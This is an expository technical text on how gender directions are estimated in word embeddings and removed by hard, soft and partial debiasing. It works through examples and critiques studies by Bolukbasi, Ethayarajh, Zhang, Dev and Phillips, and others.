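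The last row of the table shows an easy mistake. Standard software for principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of its input. If a researcher enters the three differences, the software subtracts (0.9, 0.1) from each and leaves (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.3) and (0.0, 0.2). Subtracting the mean removes what the three pairs had in common, which was gender, and leaves how they differ from one another, which is mostly formality. The software therefore returns a formality direction. The mistake is hard to spot from the output because this component also accounts for 95% of the remaining variation. Centring each pair on its own midpoint avoids the problem, because the points dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2 average to zero and the software has nothing more to subtract.

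If the third pair were reversed, like the bride–groom entry described earlier, the mean direction would tilt to (0.95, −0.32), but the pair-centred component would not change.

Tilts of this size have little effect on strongly gendered words, but they can change whether a weakly gendered word is scored as male or female. A word with the vector (0.1, 0.6) has a projection of −0.05 on the second pair's direction, which is slightly female, and 0.28 on the third pair's, which is clearly male. Its projection on the mean direction is 0.17.

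### Evidence for a single direction

If the two words of every pair differed only in gender, the differences between their vectors would all be identical. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate this with a caricature in which "grandmother" is "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" is "wise" plus "guy", so subtracting the second from the first leaves gal − guy. They give three reasons why real differences are not parallel. Some words have several senses, as "grandfather" does because it is also a verb. Each pair also has its own biases, so the contrast between "gal" and "guy" is not quite the contrast between "mother" and "father". And any collection of text is finite, so chance affects the word counts and therefore the vectors.

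To see how much the differences have in common, they took their ten pairs, scaled each difference to length 1 and computed the principal components. The first component accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other. If the ten vectors had pointed in unrelated directions, each component would have accounted for roughly a tenth. When they repeated the calculation with ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, averaging over 1,000 draws, the shares fell off gradually.

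The first component can be less dominant. Guilbeault and Desikan computed it for ten pairs in each of four other languages, and it accounted for 43% of the variation in Dutch, 34% in Estonian, 29% in Chinese and 26% in Persian. All ten pairs pointed the same way along it in all four languages, so the pairs share something. But more than half of the difference between paired words lies in other directions.

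Random vectors are also a weak comparison, because any ten pairs with a relation in common, such as countries and their capitals, would probably have a strong first component too. A harder test keeps the same gendered words but matches them with the wrong partners. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, ran this test on vectors they trained on New York Times articles, and van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiment from the published description. With correct pairs, the first component was almost always much stronger than the rest, and it put male words at one end and female words at the other. With shuffled pairs, the strength usually declined more gradually from one component to the next. Gendered words still appeared near the ends of the first component, but "she" and "his" were at the same end.

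Van der Togt and colleagues also found some exceptions, where shuffled pairs had a stronger first component than correct ones. Explaining a high share of the variation is therefore not enough to show that a component represents gender, and a researcher also needs to look at the words at its two ends.

### Bias as a projection

With a direction in hand, the bias of a word is its projection onto that direction:

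bias(w) = w · g

If both vectors have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. The measure is closely related to WEAT. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, point out that cos(w, he) − cos(w, she) equals w · (he − she) for unit vectors. WEAT association and projection therefore rank words identically when each method uses only one pair.

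To score a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues average the projections of words that should be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

N is the set of neutral words and |N| is how many there are. The formula uses absolute values so that male and female leanings do not cancel out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Suppose three occupations have cosines of 0.3, −0.1 and 0. With c = 1, DirectBias is their average absolute value, 0.13. With c = 2 it is 0.03, and the first word contributes nine-tenths of it. With c = 0, every word with any leaning counts as 1, so the score is 0.67. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest c = 0, the strictest setting, for decisions such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. But cosines in real embeddings are almost never exactly zero, so with c = 0 nearly every untreated embedding would score 1.

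For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The number alone is weak evidence, since random vectors in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with g. The match with crowd workers' ratings, described earlier, is better evidence because random vectors would not produce it.

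DirectBias also misses a kind of bias that appears between two neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps only because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimate how much of such a similarity comes from gender. They split each vector into its projection onto g and the remainder, written w⊥, and calculate how far the similarity changes when only the remainders count:

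β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

By this measure, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" and 38% of that between "homemaker" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" the figure is −1%, as one would expect of two words from the same sport.

### Comparing the vectors with the text

Scaling every word to length 1 throws away information, because the length of a vector depends partly on how common the word is. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, therefore leave the word vector at its original length and take its dot product with a unit-length g. They call the result the relational inner product association, or RIPA. If g comes from a single pair, and if the vectors reproduce the word counts perfectly, then RIPA is proportional to

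log [p(w | he) / p(w | she)]

where p(w | he) is the probability of finding the word w near "he". This makes it possible to calculate how gendered a word should be according to the text and compare that with how gendered its vector is.

Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. "Nurse" scored −0.19 in the text and −1.05 in the vectors, so training made its female association several times stronger. Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average size of the score rose from 0.25 to 0.45. For 200 common words chosen at random, it hardly changed (0.13 and 0.12). They suggest that training strengthens associations already in the text because two words that share many neighbours can have similar vectors even if they seldom appear together.

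The comparison depends on two constants of the embedding model, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The contrast between stereotyped and random words is more reliable because the same constants apply to both groups.

### Directions from names and from a tested pair

First names offer a way to find a gender direction without a pair list. When Dev and Phillips ranked the words in a set of GloVe vectors by how gendered they were, many of the top words were names. They then took the ten most common male and ten most common female names, leaving out ambiguous ones such as Hope. Names have no natural counterparts, and pairing them at random struck Dev and Phillips as imprecise. They used the averages instead:

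g = (s − m) / |s − m|

Here s is the average vector of the female names and m is the average vector of the male names. The direction defined by these averages had a dot product of 0.809 with the direction from the word pairs, an angle of 36 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.05 in magnitude, so the names and the gendered words give similar directions.

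The two directions are not identical, though. Squaring 0.809 gives 0.65, so about a third of the name direction, measured by squared length, lies outside the word-pair direction. Dev and Phillips show that names also carry associations with race, nationality and age. Averaging ten names cancels these associations only if they are balanced between the female and male names. If the common female names in a text belong to younger people than the male ones, the direction will partly reflect age as well as gender.

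Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, used a single pair, himself–herself, which they chose after testing five pronoun pairs, including he–she. They calculated a direction from each pair, removed each direction in turn from a separate set of gendered pairs drawn from WordNet, and measured how far apart the members of those pairs remained. Removing the himself–herself direction brought them closest together.

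The choice of "himself" and "herself" fits the crowd test by Bolukbasi and colleagues, where the pair was one of the two best on words gendered by definition. It also makes sense linguistically, since both words have few other meanings. But the WordNet test only measures how well a pair captures gender by definition, so a pair could pass it and still miss the stereotypes that debiasing aims to remove.

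### How much depends on the pair

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of a single pair matters. They used each of the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues to label 320 professions male or female in the Google News vectors. They measured agreement among the ten sets of labels with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also counted how often switching from one pair to another changed a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary.

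| Measure | Agreement among the ten pairs (kappa) | Switches that moved the score by over one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, or WEAT association with one pair | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Share of male- and female-leaning words among the 100 nearest neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

Only about a quarter of the professions had the same gender under all ten pairs, whether measured by projection or by RIPA. For example, "surgeon" was male using she–he and female using woman–man.

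This result conflicts less with the crowd test than it appears to. The pairs averaged 88% accuracy on definitional words in that test, and ten pairs with that accuracy would all agree on only about 28% of words if their errors were independent. Professions are also harder to sort than words that people chose because they were gendered. Some of the disagreement may also arise because a pair can shift every profession slightly towards the female end, which changes many labels but leaves the professions in the same order.

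Zhang and colleagues also made changes that should hardly matter. When they capitalised the pairs, agreement between the gal–guy and Gal–Guy versions of the projection measure fell to 0.03, close to chance, possibly because Guy and Gal are also first names. When they changed the form of the target word, "surgeon" was male but "surgeons" was female, measured with she–he. They also tested animal names whose gender is part of their definition, such as "hen" and "rooster", and traits that a psychological inventory from the 1970s lists as desirable in men or women. Average agreement with the expected gender ranged from 0.17 to 0.42, depending on the measure and the word list, and "bull" was classified as female under one combination of measure and pair.

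These findings contradict the claim by Ethayarajh and colleagues that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair, and that replacing man–woman with king–queen would have a negligible effect. They assume that the two pairs have roughly the same difference vector. If that were true of the ten standard pairs, RIPA would have given nearly the same labels with each pair, but the kappa of 0.42 shows that it did not. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is therefore a strong reason not to rely on one pair, but weaker evidence against a direction calculated from all ten together, which they did not test.

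Larger sets of words can also give unstable results. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 earlier papers. They took several sets that different researchers had used to represent women and measured how close the average vector of each set was to a vector for unpleasantness. The sets gave similar results in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history and biography, and also varied in the Google News vectors. The choice of set could therefore determine whether a researcher finds that a text associates women with unpleasantness. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same variation when they repeated the analysis.

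Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a direction separates the words used to build it. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction and took the gap between the average ranks of the female and male words, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Kinship terms such as sister, aunt, brother and uncle scored 0.909. A set whose female words begin with countrywoman, sororal and witches, and whose male words begin with countryman, fraternal and wizards, scored 0.375. This set appears to be the list of 222 pairs, which has similarly unusual entries. If so, its length did not make up for the rarity of many of its words. The vectors came from fairly small collections of text, in which a rare word may appear only a dozen times, so the list might do better in an embedding trained on more text.

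### Choosing words to fix a WEAT result

WEAT does not need pairs, but its result depends on which attribute words stand for male and female. Ethayarajh and colleagues show how easily a researcher could exploit this dependence. They compared two gender-neutral words, "door" and "curtain". "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had an effect size of 2, the largest possible.

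The effect size could not have been anything else. With one target word on each side, the top of the WEAT formula is s₁ − s₂, the difference between the two words' associations. The bottom is the standard deviation of the same two numbers, which is half the distance between them:

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = ±2

The size of the difference cancels out. In another example, "dog" and "cat" differed by only 0.001 in their association with "womanly" and "manly", but the effect size was still 2.

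This is an extreme case, since WEAT normally compares groups of several words. With more words, the effect size is no longer fixed in advance, and it is harder to find a set of attribute words that gives the answer one wants. But because WEAT divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences can still produce a large d if they are consistent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues identify a second problem that adding more words does not fix. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each vector, and more common words tend to have longer vectors. If "he" is much more frequent than "she" in a text, a word equally associated with both, as measured by dot product, will have unequal cosines with them. WEAT will then show a bias that comes from word frequency. Everyday gender pairs are often roughly equal in frequency, which limits the error, but pairs such as governor–governess differ more.

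### One correlation under many pair sets

The largest recent test of pair choice is in the supplement to Guilbeault and Desikan's study, which found that abstract words lean male. To check whether this holds outside English, they repeated the analysis in several languages and recalculated the result with many different sets of pairs. For Chinese, they used 23,961 two-character words that people in Hong Kong had rated for concreteness. A negative correlation means that male-leaning words are more abstract.

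| Chinese pairs behind the direction | Correlation with concreteness |
|---|---|
| Five pairs, mean difference | −0.111 |
| The same five without father–mother | −0.040 |
| The same five without male–female | −0.168 |
| Ten pairs, mean difference | −0.193 |
| Ten pairs, first principal component | −0.191 |
| Mr–Ms alone | −0.332 |
| He–she alone | −0.266 |
| Boy–girl alone | 0.004 |
| Male–female alone | 0.139 |

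A study that relied on a single pair could have reported a fairly strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect, depending on the pair. Guilbeault and Desikan trace the extreme results to the words' second meanings. The Chinese words for "male" and "female" in one pair belong to medical and sexual-health writing, so the male end of that direction consists of concrete words such as "testicle" and "foreskin". The word for "Mr" can also mean a teacher or master, which draws in scholarly vocabulary.

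The problem was worse in Dutch. Five kinship and role pairs gave a correlation of −0.268, but a set that included the pronouns gave +0.217, and he–she alone gave +0.365. The Dutch word for "she" also means "they", and the word for "her" also means "hair". The supposedly female end of the he–she direction included words such as "we" and "their". Guilbeault and Desikan had excluded these pronouns from their main analysis because of the double meanings, and had fixed the main pairs before looking at any results. Without those precautions, readers could reasonably suspect them of picking pairs to suit the conclusion.

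Averages over several unambiguous pairs were much steadier, and all of them gave a negative correlation in Dutch, Estonian, Chinese and Persian. The method of calculation made no real difference for the ten Chinese pairs, but in Dutch the mean difference gave −0.292 and the principal component −0.215. The sign of the correlation therefore looks secure, but its size seems uncertain. When a single pair was left out of the Chinese set of five, the correlation ranged from −0.040 to −0.168, depending on the pair.

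A common check on a gender direction would not have revealed this uncertainty. The five-pair Chinese direction placed the male word above the female word in all 18 pairs that Guilbeault and Desikan held back for testing. Passing such a test shows that a direction separates male words from female words, but the direction may also carry other meanings, which can change the scores of ordinary words.

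### Languages with grammatical gender

Every noun in Spanish and French is masculine or feminine, including nouns for objects, which adds a complication that English mostly lacks. In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine and "libro" (book) is masculine. Articles and adjectives have to match the noun, so "mesa" appears with "la" and "una", just as "mujer" (woman) does. A program that learns from neighbouring words will therefore give "mesa" some of the same features as "mujer", even if nobody thinks of tables as female.

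Choosing the pairs carefully does not help, because the words for people have grammatical gender too. The difference between the Spanish words "hombre" (man) and "mujer" (woman) combines a contrast between men and women with a contrast between masculine and feminine grammar. If a researcher measures bias along that difference, many words for furniture will appear to have a gender stereotype because of their grammatical gender. Removing the difference would also damage information that a program needs to write correct sentences.

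Zhou and colleagues proposed a solution in 2019, which Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, take as their starting point. It uses two directions. One comes from gendered pairs in the usual way. The other, the grammatical direction, comes from a large number of masculine and feminine nouns. Subtracting the grammatical part from the first direction leaves the part that concerns people:

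g(people) = g(pairs) − [g(pairs) · g(grammar)] g(grammar)

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the pairs give the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the grammatical direction is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.6, so the formula subtracts (0, 0.6) and leaves (0.8, 0), which scales to (1, 0). If the word for "table" has the vector (0, −0.5), its projection on the original direction is −0.3, which makes it look distinctly female, but its projection on the corrected direction is 0.

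Zhou and colleagues worked with fixed word vectors, and Xiao and Li extended the idea to the contextual vectors that language models produce. They collected about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for inanimate things, half masculine and half feminine in each language. They put every noun into the same ten neutral sentence templates, which keep the topic constant so that the masculine and feminine nouns differ as little as possible except in grammar. They also gathered real sentences from Wikipedia.

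They then compared three ways to calculate the grammatical direction. The first subtracts the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, like the mean of differences for word pairs. The other two use classifiers. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates the two groups relative to their internal spread, and a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between them. They wanted a direction whose removal would take grammatical gender out of the nouns for objects but preserve the difference between the masculine and feminine forms of 100 occupations, such as "actor" and "actriz".

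The simple difference of averages did best, and the templates gave a cleaner direction than the Wikipedia sentences. Xiao and Li also tried giving less weight to nouns with strong cultural associations, such as "luna" (moon), which Spanish writers often associate with femininity, but the best results came without weighting. Averaging thousands of nouns probably already cancels out most of their individual meanings, whereas a classifier can use any accidental feature that helps separate the nouns in its training set.

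"Actor" and "actriz" differ both in grammar and in whom they describe, so a method that removed grammatical gender perfectly should bring them somewhat closer together, but that would count against it in the occupation test. Occupations with a single form for everyone, such as "dentista" in Spanish, would avoid this problem, because any gender leaning in the noun would have to come from stereotype or from the articles around it. Xiao and Li left such words out because they have no second form to compare.

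## Removing the gender direction from finished vectors

Once researchers have a gender direction, they can subtract it from an existing set of vectors without retraining. The best-known method is hard debiasing, which makes neutral words exactly as close to one member of a chosen pair as to the other. This holds only for words and pairs that someone has put on the right lists, and mistakes in those lists cause many of the method's problems.

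### Professors without gender

Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, removed gender from word vectors before hard debiasing existed. The vectors came from about 14 million student reviews on the website RateMyProfessors. The operation, vector rejection, subtracts a word's projection onto a direction g of length 1:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Schmidt removed the gender direction from every word in the vocabulary, first using he − she and then man − woman. Before this, the words closest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, the closest word was "he", and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. "Professor" had replaced "teacher", which Schmidt attributes to students using the grander title more often for men.

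When the he − she and man − woman directions are removed in turn, the second subtraction puts back a little of what the first took out, unless the two directions are at right angles. Removing the whole plane that contains both would avoid this.

Schmidt also used the altered vectors to generate a list of word pairs. A male-leaning and a female-leaning word formed a pair if each was the other's closest match after the gender direction was removed, which gave 377 pairs. The best matches included he–she and uncle–aunt, with genius–goddess and surgeon–nurse ranked only slightly lower. A list made this way mixes pairs that differ in gender by definition with pairs that reflect stereotypes. This suited Schmidt, who wanted to understand how students write about gender, not to correct it. But software that has to identify a waitress as a woman can't use vectors with all the gender removed.

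### Neutralizing

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked independently of Schmidt and wanted vectors that software could use. Hard debiasing therefore leaves the exempt words alone and subtracts the gender direction only from the rest. This first step, which they call neutralizing, also scales the result back to length 1:

w′ = w⊥ / |w⊥|, where w⊥ = w − (w · g) g

Suppose vectors have three coordinates and the gender direction is (1, 0, 0), with male words on the positive side. "Nurse" has the vector (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48), so it leans female. Subtracting its projection onto the gender direction leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives the unit vector (0, 0.8, 0.6).

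The rescaling makes the other coordinates larger, so it also changes how close neutral words are to each other. If "babysit" is (0, 1, 0), its similarity to "nurse" rises from 0.64 to 0.8. The change is large because "nurse" has a strong gender component in this example. In the Google News vectors, the average occupation has a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. Removing the gender component from a word with that cosine takes away less than 1% of its squared length.

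### Equalizing

Neutralizing doesn't change "babysit", because its gender component is already zero. But if "grandmother" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), "babysit" has a similarity of 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather". The difference comes from the second coordinate, which is 0.8 for "grandmother" and 0 for "grandfather".

The balancing step, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call equalizing, removes differences of this kind. For a male word m and its female counterpart f, it first finds their midpoint and takes out the midpoint's gender component:

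μ = (m + f)/2, ν = μ − (μ · g) g

Both words then get the same vector ν, plus equal and opposite amounts of gender:

m′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g, f′ = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

The square root is the amount that brings each vector to length 1. In the example, the midpoint is (0, 0.4, 0.4), which has no gender component, so ν is the same. Its squared length is 0.32, and √0.68 is about 0.82. "Grandmother" becomes (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and "grandfather" becomes (0.82, 0.4, 0.4). The similarities change as follows:

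| Word and stage | Similarity to "grandmother" | Similarity to "grandfather" |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse", original vectors | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| "Nurse", after neutralizing | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| "Nurse", after both steps | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| "Babysit", original vectors | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "Babysit", after neutralizing | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "Babysit", after both steps | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Subtracting the midpoint's gender component from each word's puts the two words in a pair on opposite sides of the gender direction. This matters for pairs such as male–female, because both words lie on the female side in the Google News vectors. If the method only rescaled their gender components, both words would stay on that side and end up with identical vectors.

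Equalizing also has the side effect of turning a pair's other differences into gender differences. The two grandparent vectors are 1.65 apart before and after the step, but originally only part of that distance lay along the gender direction, and now all of it does. With a mismatched pair such as priest–nun, a difference in religious role would become a difference in gender.

### What the two steps guarantee

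Bolukbasi and colleagues prove that, after both steps, every neutralized word is equally similar to both members of every equalized pair and equally distant from them. A neutralized word's vector w has no gender component, and the difference m′ − f′ between the pair's vectors lies entirely along the gender direction, so their dot product is zero and w · m′ = w · f′. The distances are equal because all the vectors have length 1, which makes the squared distance between w and m′ equal to 2 − 2(w · m′), and likewise for f′.

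The guarantee holds only for equalized pairs. If "grandmother" and "grandfather" were not on the list, "nurse" would stay closer to "grandmother" (0.64) than to "grandfather" (0.48). The guarantee also doesn't cover similarities between neutral words, so "nurse" can stay close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female jobs, and researchers can often recover a word's original gender leaning from such neighbours.

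The guarantee also does not cover biases other than gender. *WRING Out The Bias* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, found that projection removed the bias it targeted but could strengthen biases that the researchers had not considered. This is a reason to check whether debiasing word vectors strengthens other biases, but it is not evidence that it does, because the models in the study compute their vectors differently from word2vec.

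### Soft debiasing

Equalizing discards some useful distinctions, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a gentler alternative, soft debiasing, which looks for a single linear transformation T to apply to every word. T should change the similarities between words as little as possible while bringing neutral words close to a right angle with the gender direction. These two aims become one sum to minimize:

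Σ (Tu · Tv − u · v)² + λ Σ (Tn · Tg)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of words u and v, and the second over the neutral words n. A larger λ gives more weight to removing gender, and when λ is zero the best choice is to change nothing. If T halved the first coordinate in the earlier example, the gender component of "nurse" would shrink from −0.6 to −0.3 before rescaling. The second sum would fall, but the first would rise, partly because "nurse" and "grandmother" would become less similar.

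Solving this directly is impractical because, with 400,000 words, the table of all pairwise dot products has 160 billion entries. Bolukbasi and colleagues use a matrix decomposition to reduce the first sum to a calculation on a 300 × 300 matrix, which a standard optimization program can handle.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" states that a large λ gives the same result as hard debiasing. This is true for the neutral words, but T applies to every word. Because thousands of neutral words point in all directions, T can bring the second sum to zero only by erasing the gender direction completely, which removes it from "king" and "queen" too. Soft debiasing with a large λ is therefore closer to Schmidt's approach than to hard debiasing.

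The researchers used λ = 0.2 and found soft debiasing less effective at removing stereotypes. This may be because a λ of 0.2 gives gender very little weight. With a vocabulary of 26,377 words, the first sum in the formula has almost 700 million terms and the second only about 26,000. The researchers do not report results for other values of λ.

*Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) lets the user set the strength of hard debiasing separately for each group of words. A user could remove the gender component fully from occupation words and only partly from clothing words, but would have to justify each setting.

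### The original results

To test hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues again generated 150 she–he analogies, this time from the debiased vectors, and asked crowd workers to rate them. The share that a majority judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, or from 29 pairs to 9. These counts match the published ratings if a majority means at least six votes out of ten. With the five-vote threshold stated elsewhere in the paper, the counts would be 38 and 13, a similar drop. The number of pairs that workers judged appropriate stayed about the same.

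The drop is less impressive than it looks because the method makes part of it inevitable. The program looks for pairs whose difference runs parallel to she − he. Once two words are neutralized, their difference has no gender component, so a pair such as nurse–surgeon can hardly score well, even if the two vectors keep other associations. Every pair on the published list of results after debiasing contains at least one exempt word. The remaining stereotyped pairs, such as hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper, combine an exempt word with a neutralized one.

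Bolukbasi and colleagues had no correct answers for associations between neutral words, so they looked at examples. They ranked occupations along the line from "softball" to "football". Before debiasing, the five occupations nearest "softball" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. Three of the stereotyped jobs dropped out of the top five, but "bookkeeper" only fell from second to fourth.

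Debiasing hardly changed scores on standard tests of the vectors' quality:

| Test | Original vectors | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word-similarity test | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Second word-similarity test | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogy test | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

One would expect this from removing one direction out of 300 when most words have only a small component along it. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they applied hard debiasing to GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The analogy score stayed at 70.8, and none of the six similarity scores fell by more than a point.

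Dev and Phillips reported much larger losses, also with GloVe vectors from Wikipedia. On one similarity test, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.637 to 0.537, while Zhao and colleagues reported a drop from 62.0 to 61.2 on a test built from the same word pairs. But Dev and Phillips's figures may be wrong, because all three of their quality scores for hard debiasing match, to three decimal places, their scores for a different method, which swaps gendered words in the training text 75% of the time. A copying error would explain the match, so the other two studies are a better guide to how much hard debiasing lowers quality.

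### Choosing the words to leave alone

The weakest step in hard debiasing is deciding which words to exempt. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a linear support vector machine to extend the 218 hand-picked words to 6,449. They trained it to separate the 218 words from the other 26,159 in the filtered vocabulary, then applied it to the words they had filtered out, including capitalised and rarer words.

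The classifier's balanced accuracy of 95% makes it seem more reliable than it is, because neutral words far outnumber gendered ones. If a classifier were right about 95% of each group, it would find 207 of the 218 gendered words among the filtered words but also mislabel about 1,300 neutral ones, so only about one in seven of the words it labeled gendered would be gendered. The F-score of 0.627 shows that the real classifier did better than this, but the score is still low. If the classifier made both kinds of error equally often, 37% of the words it labeled gendered would be neutral, and it would miss 37% of the gendered words.

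In the three-coordinate example, labelling "grandmother" neutral would turn its vector into (0, 1, 0), the same as "babysit". A neutral word mislabelled as gendered can end up with a stronger stereotype than before. If "nurse" were mislabelled this way, its similarities to the two grandparent words would change from 0.87 and 0.02 to 0.94 and −0.05, because equalizing gave those words larger gender components.

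Zhao and colleagues tested how the method affects gendered words that it fails to identify as gendered. Each question offered four word pairs, one gendered by definition, one by stereotype, and two unrelated to gender. The task was to use the vectors to find the pair most like he–she, and the definitional pair was the correct answer. On 40 questions built from two definitional pairs that were not among the seed words, the original GloVe vectors gave the correct answer 57.5% of the time and the hard-debiased vectors 25%, the same as random guessing. The test is small because it uses only two definitional pairs, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

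Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the extended list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" as gendered words. They also report that "godfather" was missing, although it is one of the 218 words printed in the original paper, so the list they examined may differ from the printed one. They then checked which known analogies remained after debiasing, counting only strongly gendered ones. With the extended list, 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones remained, although the method is meant to keep the appropriate analogies and remove the stereotyped ones.

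Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest choosing the words automatically with two directions, one from definitional pairs such as man–woman and the other from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife. The program neutralizes a word only if its projection onto the stereotype direction is larger than its projection onto the definitional one. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones survived. The projection itself was the same, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of words. But the rule needs a list of stereotyped pairs, and they do not mention holding out any analogies for testing.

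Their 80.0% is hard to reconcile with the sharp drop Bolukbasi and colleagues reported. The two teams used different vectors, and one tested whether old analogies survived while the other generated new ones. Both results still suggest that stereotypes survive mainly through words that were not neutralized.

### Projecting every word

Dev and Phillips avoid the problem by dropping the exempt list and projecting every word, as Schmidt did, though with a single direction. "He" and "she" then end up with nearly the same vector. To test this, they ranked professions by closeness to a set of male words and again by closeness to the matching female words, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.798 in the original vectors, 0.917 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after projecting every word. The last figure was almost inevitable, because the male and female words had become nearly interchangeable.

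Partial projection keeps some of a word's gender component, with the amount depending on the length of the rest of its vector. It did slightly better than full projection on the analogy test (0.569 to 0.571, against 0.565) and about the same on the other tests. A third option is to subtract the gender direction g from every word vector. This shifts all the vectors equally, so the distances between words stay the same, but the cosines change.

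These methods are still in use. Kocadag, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, point out that fixed word vectors take less computation than those of language models. They applied all three methods to combinations of gender and race, removing directions for warmth and competence instead of gender. Partial projection changed the vectors least. Full projection sometimes did better on analogies but changed more of the words' neighbourhoods.

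### When projection matches an unbiased text

Projection can do more than move words around, according to a theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues. They showed that, under certain conditions, it gives the same result as training on a text with no gender bias. Embedding programs such as word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table M, in which the entry M(w, x) records how strongly word w is associated with neighbour x. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the table unbiased with respect to a set of pairs if, for every word w outside the set and every pair (x, y) in it,

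M(w, x) = M(w, y)

"Door", for example, would have to be associated equally with "male" and "female". According to the theorem, if a researcher subtracts from each such word's vector its projection onto all the differences x − y, the table rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased in this sense.

The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, so that M(w, x) is the dot product of w's vector with x's neighbour vector. Under some further assumptions about the geometry, each neighbour vector is the word's ordinary vector multiplied by a constant k. Then

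M(w, x) − M(w, y) = k w · (x − y)

Projection makes the right-hand side zero, so the two entries must be equal.

Hard debiasing, as Bolukbasi and colleagues carried it out, does not meet the conditions:

- **Perfect reproduction.** A few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce the whole table. The team's own comparison, described earlier, found "nurse" several times more female in the vectors than in the text.
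- **Original lengths.** The vectors must keep the lengths that training gave them, but Bolukbasi and colleagues scale them all to 1.
- **Every difference.** The researcher must remove every direction that the pair differences span, which can mean ten directions for ten pairs. Hard debiasing removes only the first principal component.
- **Every word.** The theorem applies to all words outside the pairs, including "queen" and "waitress". Its definition of bias makes no distinction between definitions and stereotypes.

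A small example shows why removing one direction isn't enough. Suppose two word pairs have the differences (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, −0.2, 0), whose first principal component is (1, 0, 0). Removing that component from the word vector (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.5, 0.8), which still has dot products of 0.1 and −0.1 with the two differences. Removing the directions of both differences leaves (0, 0, 0.8) and makes both dot products zero, but it deletes the second coordinate, which may have held information unrelated to gender.

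In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) measured how removing gender components changed GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among the differences between paired words' vectors, and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first component brought neutral words' projections onto the gender direction close to zero, as expected by construction. Removing more components barely reduced these projections further, but it moved words steadily further from their original positions and, overall, preserved fewer of their nearest neighbours.

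Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the listed pairs. Removing the direction man − woman does not guarantee that a word is equally associated with "policeman" and "policewoman", because those two words' vectors may differ in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why other researchers could still group words by gender after debiasing.

### Gender information that people need

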